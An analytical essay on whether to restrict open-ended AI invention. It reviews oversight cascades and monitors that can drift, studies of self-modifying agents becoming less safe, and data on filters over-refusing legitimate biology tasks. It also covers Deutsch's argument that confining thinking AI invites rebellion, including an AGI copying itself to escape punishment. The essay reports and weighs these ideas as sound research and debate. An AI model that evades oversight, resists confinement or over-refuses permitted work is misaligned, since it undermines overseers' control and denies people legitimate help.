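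Ecoffet and colleagues admitted that they had few confident recommendations and proposed experiments instead. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, split it into several copies with different random choices, and measure how far the copies diverged. If the copies ended up in similar places, the search would be more predictable than its surprises suggest. Another proposal, selective discovery, would test whether a search can find good solutions of the kinds people want without ever finding good solutions of the kinds they don't. In a simple version, a program controlling a robot would discover as many new ways of moving as it could without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because the program must recognize a crash in advance, and dangerous inventions are much harder to recognize in advance than crashes.

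### Safety as part of a useful system

Hughes and colleagues call solutions to the safety problems of open-ended systems "minimum specifications" for any system that people should want to build, rather than treating safety as something to add to a finished system. Their argument follows from their definition of open-endedness, which requires that an observer can learn from what the system produces. If people stop understanding its output, they can't give it informed direction, and for them it is no longer open-ended.

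This gives developers less reason to keep people informed than it seems to, because they can sell or publish results that people have not learned from. For example, a patient may be happy to take a drug that works even if nobody understands why.

People who understand an open-ended system may still be unable to direct it. A system exploring all possible proteins could spend its time on useless ones, so people need a way to direct it even if nothing it makes is dangerous. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people could help choose which artifacts the system develops further. The system would also have to point out unexpected and important results, because people can't look through everything.

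For the system's own actions, Hughes and colleagues would borrow methods from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Some of these methods keep the program from trying dangerous actions while it learns, and others penalize large side effects. They also want governments to be ready to change rules quickly, even after a new artifact is in use, and to prevent feedback loops like the "flash crashes" of financial markets.

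Since some failures will be impossible to foresee, one proposal is to make safety anti-fragile, meaning that it gets stronger as people respond to each failure. This works only if people survive each failure well enough to learn from it. The plan is reasonable for faulty software, but it needs stricter limits wherever the first failure could be catastrophic, as with a new pathogen.

### The risks of an AI that keeps changing

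*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, by Sheth and colleagues, is less strict in most of its argument than its title suggests. They reject limiting creativity in general until people fully understand safety. They worry about unconstrained deployment in settings where a failure could be severe or irreversible. In one passage they call for addressing the risks before "further development", but elsewhere they call for this only before large-scale deployment, which fits the rest of the paper better.

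They list seven risks. The first is that people can't predict what an open-ended system will produce, so they can't predict all the harm it might cause. The second is that giving the system more creativity means having less control over it, and guidance that worked at first may stop working as it gains skills. The third is misalignment. The system has no fixed objective to compare its behaviour with, and its aims may emerge from the process and keep shifting. Parts that are safe separately can also be harmful together.

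The next two risks are practical. Small differences early in a run can lead to very different results, so investigators may be unable to repeat the run or find out what caused a failure. A long search may also be expensive and produce nothing. FunSearch, a program that uses a language model to search for mathematical ideas, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins.

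The sixth risk is to society. New ideas might arrive faster than institutions can absorb them, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the harm those ideas cause. Sheth and colleagues also worry that people who see many machine-made ideas could gradually adopt the values in them. An AI might then appear to match human values because people's values had changed, and a survey of users would not reveal the problem. The seventh risk is that speed, novelty and safety conflict.

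Human research shares several of these problems, since it also wastes money and produces ideas faster than laws can adapt. The clearest difference with open-ended AI is that the system people are using may have changed since they tested it a month earlier.

### When a safety certificate stops applying

Sheth and colleagues express this last problem as a formula. R_t(A) is the harm that an observer at time t expects from an artifact A, and ε is the highest acceptable level. A safety certificate fails over time if

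∃ t < t′ < t* : R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

Suppose the limit on expected harm, ε, is 0.01. An observer at step 10 estimates an expected harm of 0.004 for the artifact at step 20, which is within the limit, and 0.03 for the one at step 40, which is three times the limit. A developer who approved the system because of the result for step 20 would be wrong to rely on that approval at step 40.

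However, both estimates come from the same observer at the same time. At step 10 the observer already expects trouble at step 40 and can plan to stop the system before then. The formula shows that a certificate for one artifact doesn't extend to later ones, but it doesn't describe a harm that nobody foresaw. Describing that kind of harm requires comparing estimates of the same artifact at different times. The observer might put the harm of artifact 40 at 0.002 at step 10, then at 0.03 at step 39 after learning more. CFCs followed this pattern, since the chemicals were the same in the 1970s as in 1930 and only the estimate of their harm had changed. In the worst case, the estimate stays low until the harm occurs.

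If the observer's probabilities were accurate, such reversals would be rare. An observer who updates correctly can't expect to raise an estimate on average, so a rise from 0.002 to 0.03 or more can happen in at most one case in 15. But this assumes the observer has considered how the harm could arise, and nobody had done so for the ozone layer.

Limiting the expected harm of each artifact also doesn't limit the total, because an open-ended system can keep producing artifacts indefinitely. If each artifact has an expected harm of 0.004, 250 of them have a combined expected harm of 1, a hundred times the limit for a single artifact. Developers would have to cap the total as well, or lower the limit for each artifact as the run went on.

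Sheth and colleagues' formal argument for unpredictability contains an error. They derive unpredictability from novelty, which guarantees that an observer who stops learning will find some later artifacts harder to predict. They restate this as a claim that the average probability the observer gave to the actual outcomes must fall, but that doesn't follow. For example, an observer who always gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.5 has an average logarithmic loss of 0.69. One who gives it 0.99 four times out of five and 0.001 the fifth time has a higher average loss, 1.39, but also a higher average probability, 0.79. The error matters little, because a rising loss is a fair measure of unpredictability.

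More importantly, a system's unpredictability doesn't determine how harmful it is. Ever stranger theorems can be harmless, while a program that lists slight variations on a known nerve agent is predictable and very dangerous. Sheth and colleagues apply the same kind of formula to alignment, but acknowledge that in that case it doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a certificate will lapse in practice.

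The experiments so far support their concern. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that had modified themselves with otherwise similar agents that had not, in tests designed to provoke failures. The modified agents completed more tasks in all but one combination of model and type of modification. But they also had safety failures in 32% of attempts (1,105 of 3,435), compared with 24% (833) for the unmodified agents. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that, over runs of up to 800 steps, agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless experience. Giving them experience of refusing requests made them safer, but also made them refuse too often.

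A certificate can become invalid even if the model never changes. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares language models with scientific agents built by adding a harness, a layer of software that supplies tools and instructions. Some harnesses made the same model substantially more likely to comply with harmful requests, while others made little difference. Changes in how well the agents answered science questions didn't explain the pattern, so a developer could not have detected the problem from a drop in performance. Developers therefore need to test the complete agent and retest it whenever they change any part.

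### How the limits would work

Sheth and colleagues propose oversight that adapts along with the system. Cheap automatic monitors would check every artifact and send suspicious ones to more capable and more expensive reviewers, with people at the top. For example, a simple filter might screen a thousand proposed molecules, a stronger model might examine the 30 it flagged, and a toxicologist might study the last two. The toxicologist could spend her time where it mattered most, but she would never see a dangerous molecule that the first filter failed to flag.

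Since the filter would become outdated, Sheth and colleagues suggest that the overseers could themselves be open-ended systems that learn to recognize new kinds of artifact. That might help them keep up, but the overseers could drift too, and someone would have to check them. People would still need some fixed tests that no part of the system could rewrite.

Another proposal is to keep exploration near behaviour already known to be safe. Suppose a chemical reactor has run safely at 60°C and must stay below a pressure of 10 bar. A statistical model predicts a pressure between 7 and 9 bar at 65°C and between 6 and 12 bar at 80°C. The controller may try 65°C, where even the highest predicted pressure is under the limit, but not 80°C, where the pressure could exceed it. The result at 65°C then narrows the predictions for nearby temperatures, so the safe region grows with each test.

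This approach depends on similar inputs having similar effects. That assumption holds fairly well for temperature and pressure, but often fails for molecules. Methanol differs from the alcohol in wine by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, yet a small amount can blind a person. Such a limit could therefore allow a dangerous idea that closely resembles a safe one, while blocking a harmless idea because it is unusual.

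Complexity budgets would limit how much larger or stranger each artifact could be than the one before, so that reviewers had time to follow. But a budget small enough for human readers could rule out a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though readers would not need to follow the proof to know it was correct. Budgets make more sense for artifacts that only people can judge.

Some rules would stay the same whatever the system discovered, and Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could reason about whether an action breaks them. Written instructions enforce such rules unreliably because an agent can lose or misread them. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the prompt. Separate software would intercept dangerous commands, the agent would have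 only the access it needed, and a person would have to authorize risky steps.

All of these limits need testing throughout the run. Sheth and colleagues want tests that get harder as the system becomes more capable, and attackers who try to mislead the whole process as well as a single model. They present these measures as research directions and don't claim that any is a complete solution. Anyone who requires tested safeguards before deployment must therefore accept a delay until the tests exist.

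### Safeguards before autonomy in the laboratory

The case for waiting is strongest when an AI can act on its ideas. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, argue that developers of systems that plan and run experiments must put risk control ahead of autonomy. An AI scientist could follow every step of a procedure correctly and still produce a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have expected. A malicious user could also request harmless components separately and combine them into something dangerous. Checking each request on its own would miss this, so Tang and colleagues want developers to judge sequences of actions as well as individual outputs.

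The system would begin by working autonomously only on low-risk tasks that scientists understand well. It would get more freedom as it met safety targets, and human experts would step in if a safeguard was making it perform badly. It might first be allowed to mix known buffers, then vary a well-studied reaction, and only much later choose its own reagents. This answers the demand for a complete theory, since evidence about one kind of task can justify freedom in that task without showing that the AI is safe everywhere.

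The method assumes that success at one level is evidence of how a system will behave at the next. It often is when the levels differ only in degree, as with slightly higher temperatures, but it is much weaker evidence when the next level brings a new kind of hazard. Developers can infer little from a perfect record with buffers about what a system would do with viruses, so they would need new evidence at that point.

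Tang and colleagues also propose rules for people. Developers would need certification, as car manufacturers do, and users would need a licence, as drivers do. Committees with expertise in AI safety would review autonomous research as ethics boards review clinical studies. Some dangerous tools might require a committee's approval for every use. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that thorough checks slow the system down, and they propose approving some urgent actions in advance, so that a machine could shut off an overheating reaction without waiting for a committee. They report no results showing how well the whole framework works.

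*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* argues that laboratories and journals should decide which tasks not to automate at all, even if they lose some productivity. It compares this to schools that still teach handwriting because teachers think it does more for children's development than typing, which is faster. Similarly, a laboratory might leave the choice of research questions to its scientists so that they remain able to judge the answers.

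### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues describe speed, novelty and safety as an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Speed is how quickly new artifacts appear, novelty is how original they are, and safety is how well the system avoids causing harm or breaking rules. If this is right, designers of open-ended systems always have to give something up. They could favour novelty in a game or safety in a drug-discovery system, and give up novelty in a self-driving car because it must react quickly and predictably.

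They assert the trade-off without proving it, and they offer no scales for measuring all three quantities. Their main example is the agent software OpenClaw, which gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that growth can outpace security, but there was no slower or less inventive version of OpenClaw for comparison.

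A strict version of the claim is probably false. Fixing a bug that wastes time and endangers users makes a system faster and safer without making it less inventive. Proof checkers let mathematicians accept strange proofs sooner and with more confidence than human referees could. The conflict is more likely to be real where testing takes time, as in a drug trial that must last two years because some side effects take that long to appear.

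*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* provides some support for the weaker claim that developers who never discuss the balance will tend to favour speed or novelty. Teams were sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that could reduce performance, even when they knew the risks. One participant said that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

Some researchers expect groups of AI agents to develop cooperative behaviour by themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in a controlled experiment is not evidence of safety over a long run, and that agents can also coordinate on something harmful. Other researchers think open-ended search can make AI safer by generating a great variety of attacks to test a model. Sheth and colleagues agree and want people to use it that way, but they add that the same search can produce failures that are harder to predict. The two points are compatible,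 because searching for attacks inside a test environment is less dangerous than searching with access to a laboratory.

The most sceptical view is that safeguards won't work on such systems, or will restrict them so much that they lose their value. Sheth and colleagues reply that identifying risks early can prevent both accidents and the excessive regulation that might follow. This is a plausible guess about politics, but it doesn't show that the safeguards will work. The worry about lost value is easier to examine, because researchers have begun to measure how much safeguards reduce a system's usefulness.

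### What limits cost in practice

Biology provides the clearest measurements. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One legitimate task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. One fictional task was to produce an unnamed protein that an agent could recognize as a toxin only by examining the attached sequence.

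They tested 16 combinations of model and harness, three times on each task. Depending on the combination, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from filters that AI companies place in front of the model, which seem to react to words such as "pathogen". With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%.

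These figures overstate how much filters hinder biology as a whole, because the researchers chose legitimate tasks that were likely to trigger a filter. Some of the researchers also work for LatchBio, a company with a platform for biological analyses. But the comparison between the two sets of tasks still counts against the filter, because blocking the antivenom task while allowing the toxin task hinders legitimate work without providing much protection.

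Better-targeted limits may block less harmless work. *BioTIER* (2026) reports on 52 leading models and finds that models can refuse more dangerous biology questions without refusing more ordinary ones. Most of the models answered the large majority of harmless questions, though most also gave substantive answers to some dangerous ones. Wintermute and colleagues found early signs that models can spot more hidden hazards when they have room to examine the data, but the sample was small because filters blocked so many requests.

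Refused tasks measure lost discovery only indirectly. Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory*, tried to measure discovery directly, in a simple simulated environment with two remote targets and danger zones in the way. One agent proposed unusual actions, another looked for distant but relevant ideas, and a validator could block any unsafe action before it happened. The table gives the results for the more remote target, over 20 runs of each arrangement.

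| Arrangement | Runs that found the target | Average unsafe actions carried out per run |
|---|---|---|
| All three roles, with the validator | 95% | 0 |
| The same without the validator | 25% | 28.6 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt only | 75% | 10.1 |
| Debate among similar agents | 10% | 0 |

The validator did not reduce discovery in this test, and the runs without it did much worse. The debating agents were also safe, but mainly because they attempted little. They proposed about three unsafe actions per run, compared with about 40 for the full group. Limiting what agents do may therefore hinder discovery less than making them cautious about what they propose. The evidence is weak because it comes from a small, single-author pilot in an artificial world where danger zones lay across the path to the targets. The pilot shows that a hard limit need not reduce discovery, but real laboratories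 could easily be different.

Human checks can also make AI research more useful. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out complete social-science studies on four datasets. In one setup, the AI worked on its own from start to finish. In the other, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Critical failures occurred in 72% of runs in the first setup and 16% in the second. The gap was widest, 88% against 16%, on a population register from Qing dynasty China that rarely appears in published research.

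Zhu and colleagues measured reliability, not originality, so they can't tell whether the human checks also removed some good but unusual ideas. Part of the improvement may come from people stopping bad studies rather than repairing them. Even so, many new results have little value if 72% of the studies behind them have a critical flaw, and a slower process could produce more findings that scientists can use.

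Limits also burden some researchers more than others. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) notes that filters keep legitimate researchers in sensitive fields from using the best models, and that access to unfiltered models remains restricted to large corporations. Wintermute and colleagues suggest different standards for an assistant open to the public and a platform that admits only verified life scientists. A licence like the one Tang and colleagues propose could give more researchers access, if a small university laboratory could get one as easily as a drug company.

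## The case against restricting invention in advance

To match limits to the stakes, someone has to judge the stakes before the AI has found anything. Opponents of restricting invention in advance think that people judge this badly, have no right to impose the limits, or lose too much by waiting. Others think that AI can't invent anything that would need restricting. That last view is hard to combine with the worry about waiting, because if AI can't invent, restricting it doesn't delay any cures.

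### Why ambitious goals can mislead a search

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, computer scientists who study evolution in software, argue that people seldom reach an ambitious goal by pursuing it directly. The steps on the way, which they call stepping stones, often look nothing like the goal. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) gives the example of YouTube, which began as a video dating site.

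Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm made new networks by altering the ones that scored best. In one version, robots scored well if they finished close to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, the algorithm ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing where no others had. The score of a robot x was its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

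ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed from i = 1 to k.

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour, and dist is the squared distance between the two finishing points. If a robot's three nearest neighbours finished 1, 2 and 2 units away, it scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. If they finished 10, 10 and 20 units away, it scores 200, even if it ended up further from the goal.

Novelty search and the goal-seeking version, which rewarded closeness to the goal, both solved an easier maze in all 40 runs. Novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, and the goal-seeking version needed about 56,000. In a harder maze, where dead ends came close to the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The goal-seeking version succeeded in 3, no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4.

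A second experiment used Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the most appealing of 15 variants as parents of the next batch. Other visitors could continue from any published picture. One line of descent passed through shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and produced a skull after 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then made six Picbreeder images into targets for the same software. A program, instead of visitors, selected whatever looked most like the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures in each generation.

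| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that recovered it, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The visitors looked at about 1,110 pictures on the way to the skull, while the program examined 4.5 million in each run and never found it. Even when the program succeeded, its networks were clumsy. Its versions of the simplest picture averaged 23 connections, compared with 5 in the original. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would have made matters worse, because it would have rejected the doughnut sooner. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of progress helps in choosing a direction. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman say they think people can explore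 intelligently without an objective, and they don't recommend wandering at random.

If this is right, restricting invention could do great harm. A regulator who has to rule on a line of research in advance can judge it only by what it seems to lead to, as the program judged the doughnut. If a cancer treatment depends on an odd result in virology, banning that part of virology would prevent the treatment too, and nobody would find out. The most ambitious discoveries would be the most likely to be lost, because their stepping stones are the hardest to recognize.

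But the picture experiment compares two different tasks. Picbreeder's visitors found many images, from which the researchers later chose their targets, while the program had to find one particular image. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that Picbreeder had produced the skull only once, and suggest judging a search by the variety of what it discovers. That is a sensible standard for art, but not for finding a drug to treat a particular disease.

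The mazes suggest a more serious objection. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could score well for novelty by wandering outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, close to the 2 for goal-seeking. Searching without a goal had worked because the walls confined the search. Budd and Scarfe similarly argue that creativity needs constraints. A restriction can therefore help discovery if it rules out unproductive options, but hurt it if it blocks a path to something new. A regulator can't tell from these experiments which effect a given rule would have.

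AI has also reached some very ambitious goals by aiming at them. For example, it proved the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, which people had posed long before. Stanley and Lehman could answer that the stepping stones were already in place. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted mathematics into 35 fields and found that the proof's steps were spread over about 12 of them. Mathematicians had developed much of that material for other purposes. On this account, a directed search can succeed once free exploration has produced the stepping stones, and restricting exploration now would leave fewer of them for later searches.

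### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues report a similar effect in POET, a program that evolves simulated terrains together with the agents that cross them. By moving agents between terrains, POET produced some that could cross terrain no agent had mastered through direct training. But their main claim is that an AI must be open-ended to surpass people at a wide range of tasks.

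A model trained on a fixed collection of text will eventually stop surprising an observer who has learned the patterns in that collection. Adding more text is unlikely to help, because people seldom record the failed guesses and lucky accidents that lead to an invention. Hughes and colleagues accept that a suitable dataset could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. The system would instead have to propose ideas, test them against evidence and learn from the results, as scientists do. If so, permanently banning open-ended invention would limit what AI could ever do.

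That is a drawback only if people want superhuman AI. MIRI, which wants to stop its development, could accept every step of the argument and treat it as a reason for a ban. Hughes and colleagues add that people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI, much as societies develop new institutions to govern more capable people. This is a good reason to want open-ended discovery if superhuman AI is coming anyway, but a weak reason to create those risks. Their claim also allows for specialized systems. AlphaGo surpassed people at one game, and a restriction could permit many systems like it while ruling out one that surpassed people at everything.

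### Deutsch's argument that a thinking program would be a person

David Deutsch objects to restrictions on moral grounds as well as practical ones. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, relies on five main premises:

1. To think is to create explanations, by making guesses and criticizing them.
2. Everything that thinks does so in fundamentally the same way, so a program that thinks is a person.
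3. Thinking has no fixed goal. Thinkers invent their own aims and change them as they learn.
4. Anyone who closes off part of the space of ideas, or steers a thinker with rewards and punishments, therefore damages its ability to think.
5. It is wrong to do this to a person. The victims would be entitled to rebel, and sooner or later some would.

Deutsch uses chess to illustrate the difference between thinking and ordinary computing. Programmers have improved chess programs by increasingly limiting the programs' attention to moves likely to win. A program that could think might also learn to win, but it might decide midgame that an interesting game was better than a winning one, or invent a new game. Deutsch argues that restriction destroys creativity, and his evidence is that early humans, he believes, could innovate for hundreds of thousands of years but almost never did, because their cultures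 trained children never to deviate from tradition.

He expects thinking programs to be as dangerous as people, but not more so. He argues that members of an open society have no inherent tendency to violence, so the way to avoid a robot uprising is to give these programs full rights and a place in the culture. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay with a similar outlook, calls confinement the most reliable way to create conflict with the first artificial people.

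The argument does not apply to current AI systems, so someone could accept all five premises and still support strict limits on every one of them. Deutsch says that narrowing an ordinary AI's "thoughts" harms nobody. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarizes a talk in which Deutsch called AI the opposite of AGI and said that progress in one was not progress in the other.

AI's inventions make it harder to hold that new knowledge comes only from the kind of thinker Deutsch describes. In 2019 he wrote that AGI developers would have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. AI has since produced major new mathematics on problems that people set and where success could be tested mechanically. Deutsch can't dismiss these results by saying that mathematics is special, because in *Deutsch Files III* he says that people create knowledge about mathematics in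 the same way as knowledge about physics or psychology.

He could still insist that a proof isn't always an explanation. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." That defence is less convincing for OpenAI's method of multiplying matrices, which specialists understood and extended within weeks. The simplest change to his position would be to accept that some machines create knowledge without being people, and to reserve personhood for those that choose their own problems.

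Deutsch's response to a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, lends some support to this view. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch would be convinced if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it reached the solution. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a case that partly resembles this. In November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who works for OpenAI, published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity that he developed with GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has verified the proposal, and other physicists dispute it. Even if it is correct, it would not meet the test unless the model had chosen the problem.

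A participant in an online discussion of Deutsch's earlier essay *Creative blocks* objected that creativity must be a form of search. Deutsch accepts this in a broad sense, but says the objectives of the search are themselves ideas the thinker creates along the way. So the two sides differ mainly over whether a searcher whose aims come from someone else can be fully creative.

AI's inventions provide no evidence about the moral premises of Deutsch's argument. A proof doesn't show whether the system that wrote it has interests that coercion could harm. Deutsch infers such interests from the ability to explain things, without defending the inference, but that ability might exist without them.

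The best reply to Deutsch's argument is that even if a thinking program would be a person, free people live under many restrictions. A chemist may think about any molecule but needs permission to make some of them. Scientists remain creative even though employers assign them problems and ethics boards oversee their work. Deutsch's argument is therefore much stronger against limits on what an AI may consider than against limits on what it may do.

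Deutsch also denies that AGI could outgrow human understanding. Any general-purpose computer can carry out the calculations of any other, so people with enough time and memory could think whatever an AGI could, and he expects technology to supply both. The Riemann proof gives this some support. VentureBeat reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have rewritten its 17 million lines of code in about 76,000. But they did this after the proof was finished, and being able to follow an AI eventually is less useful to someone who has to decide now whether to stop it.

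### What delay costs

If AI could find a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year, a rule that delayed it by two years would lead to 20,000 more deaths, though nobody could identify the victims. A regulator who approves a harmful drug can expect to hear from the people it hurt, but people who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it was possible. Opponents of restriction conclude that regulators will tend to be too cautious.

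The loss from restricting invention in advance depends on how much time AI saves. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The United States authorized the vaccine on 18 December, after eleven months of testing and manufacturing, even though governments had paid for much of that work to be done in parallel.

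Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has taken much longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. The company says it took about 18 months to go from searching for a protein to having a molecule ready for preclinical testing in early 2021. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually precedes approval, received a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. The whole process would then take about ten years, and an AI that designed the molecule in an afternoon would have shortened it by only about 18 months.

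AI could save more time by choosing better drugs to test. Roughly nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail, and each failure can take years. If AI raised the success rate, patients would get working drugs sooner even if every trial took as long as before. Rentosertib can't show whether this will happen, since it is a single drug and its main trial has just begun.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of this kind in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after the arrival of what he called powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. He recognized that cell growth and clinical trials take time, but expected AI to find ways around many of these limits.

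In mathematics, progress has already been at least as fast as Amodei expected in biology. According to VentureBeat, the Riemann proof took about six weeks of work on a 167-year-old problem. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released computer-checked proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant about the limits of algebraic computation. Results in physics have been less decisive. Nathaniel Craig worked with GPT-6 Astra on a long-standing obstacle to simulating the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points. He calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". In medicine, treatments have so far been approved much more slowly than Amodei forecast. His forecast is still open, because even if his five to ten years began on the earliest date he gave, they would end between 2031 and 2036.

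Delay also means less knowledge and may exclude some of the people who could produce it. VentureBeat mentions a 16-year-old student who solved combinatorial problems with an AI system she ran from her laptop. Rules that reserved inventive AI for licensed institutions would probably deny her access.

A restriction leads to deaths only if it delays treatment for patients. A safety review conducted during a clinical trial need not delay approval. A ban on open-ended exploration would not have stopped rentosertib either, because people chose the disease and the AI searched for a way to treat it. The argument from delay is much stronger against a general halt of the kind Benson-Tilsen wants.

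Waiting can also save lives. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. Because of her caution, the United States had far fewer of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere.

The two sides have to disagree about how much a pause would reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose that a one-year pause would lose a million lives that AI-designed treatments would have saved. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 1 in 8,000. If the treatments would have prevented all of the world's roughly 60 million deaths that year, the pause would need to lower the chance by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the danger at several per cent should therefore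 accept the pause if they think a year of research would remove a good part of it, and reject the pause if they expect researchers to learn little in that time.

### The claim that AI cannot truly innovate

One argument against restricting invention in advance is that language models cannot invent, so there is nothing to restrict. In its simplest form, the argument is that a model returns the words people have most often put together, so it can only repeat what is popular. On this view, a model that ignored popularity would choose words at random and have no way to pick the few good results out of the nonsense.

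The results of 2026 refute this as a claim about what AI produces, at least in mathematics. Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to repeat, and a proof checker can distinguish a valid argument from nonsense. The speed of the change also surprised experts. Zador recalls that in October 2026, five weeks before the proof appeared, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said the problem was still beyond AI and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

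The claim that AI lacks the inner process creativity requires is harder to refute. Researchers commonly call a work creative if it is original and effective, regardless of how it was made. Mark Runco, a creativity researcher whose work Budd and Scarfe discuss, adds that creators must act from their own motives and be the source of their actions. He concludes that AI has only "pseudo-creativity". Budd and Scarfe are less strict, and point out that a jet really flies even though it works nothing like an albatross. They object instead that the processes in current AI are shallow. For example, changes too small for a person to see can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. They also think that when AI does well, much of the understanding comes from constraints people supplied.

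They wrote this in January 2026, and the proofs since then are hard to call shallow. But Zador's description of the Riemann proof partly supports them. As far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. In his analysis, 29% of the links between steps in the proof join two different fields, the highest share of the five proofs he examined. He warns that he is not a mathematician and that software produced the analysis. Each step's field was assigned based on file names and the names of results, and only two of the five proofs came from AI.

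The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between combining familiar ideas, exploring within an accepted framework, and transforming that framework. On Zador's account, the Riemann proof is a spectacular case of combining and exploring. A critic can still say that AI has yet to transform a field, which is a much narrower claim than saying it can't innovate.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, so they put "proof" in quotation marks. This definition captures much of what mathematicians value. But the theorem is true whether or not anyone gains insight, and other mathematicians can build on it.

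Some critics now ask AI to pose great questions as well as answer them. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, reports a colleague's remark that no AI has come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that mathematicians take years to recognize a question as great, while AI has been capable of independent research for less than a year. He also complains that such critics keep raising the standard. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, makes the same complaint about people who say after each breakthrough that only the next one would change their minds. But the colleague has a point, because people, not AI, chose the most famous problems that AI has solved. Anyone who wants to restrict AI's choice of problems can therefore still do so before AI routinely chooses its own.

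Even if AI couldn't innovate, that would be a poor argument against restricting it, because a ban on machine inventions would then waste some administrative effort but block no discoveries. The claim about AI's process could affect whether an AI deserves credit or rights, but like the Chomskyan distinction between productive and creative machines, it matters little for safety.

### What these writers would accept instead

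Deutsch would rely on ordinary law. He argues that courts could fine an AGI that committed a crime, reducing its access to computers and other resources. An AGI might make a backup copy of itself to escape punishment, but he compares this to a gangster sending others to commit his crimes, which societies already have laws to deal with.

For AI that isn't a person, the nearest equivalent to holding an inventor liable is to make developers or users pay for the harm the AI causes. This doesn't require anyone to predict inventions, and it gives the companies that know most about a system a reason to be careful. It works less well for very large harms. A company worth $10 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most 1% of it. Governments could require insurance, but insurers would probably want to see safety tests before selling a policy, which would in effect make those tests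 a precondition.

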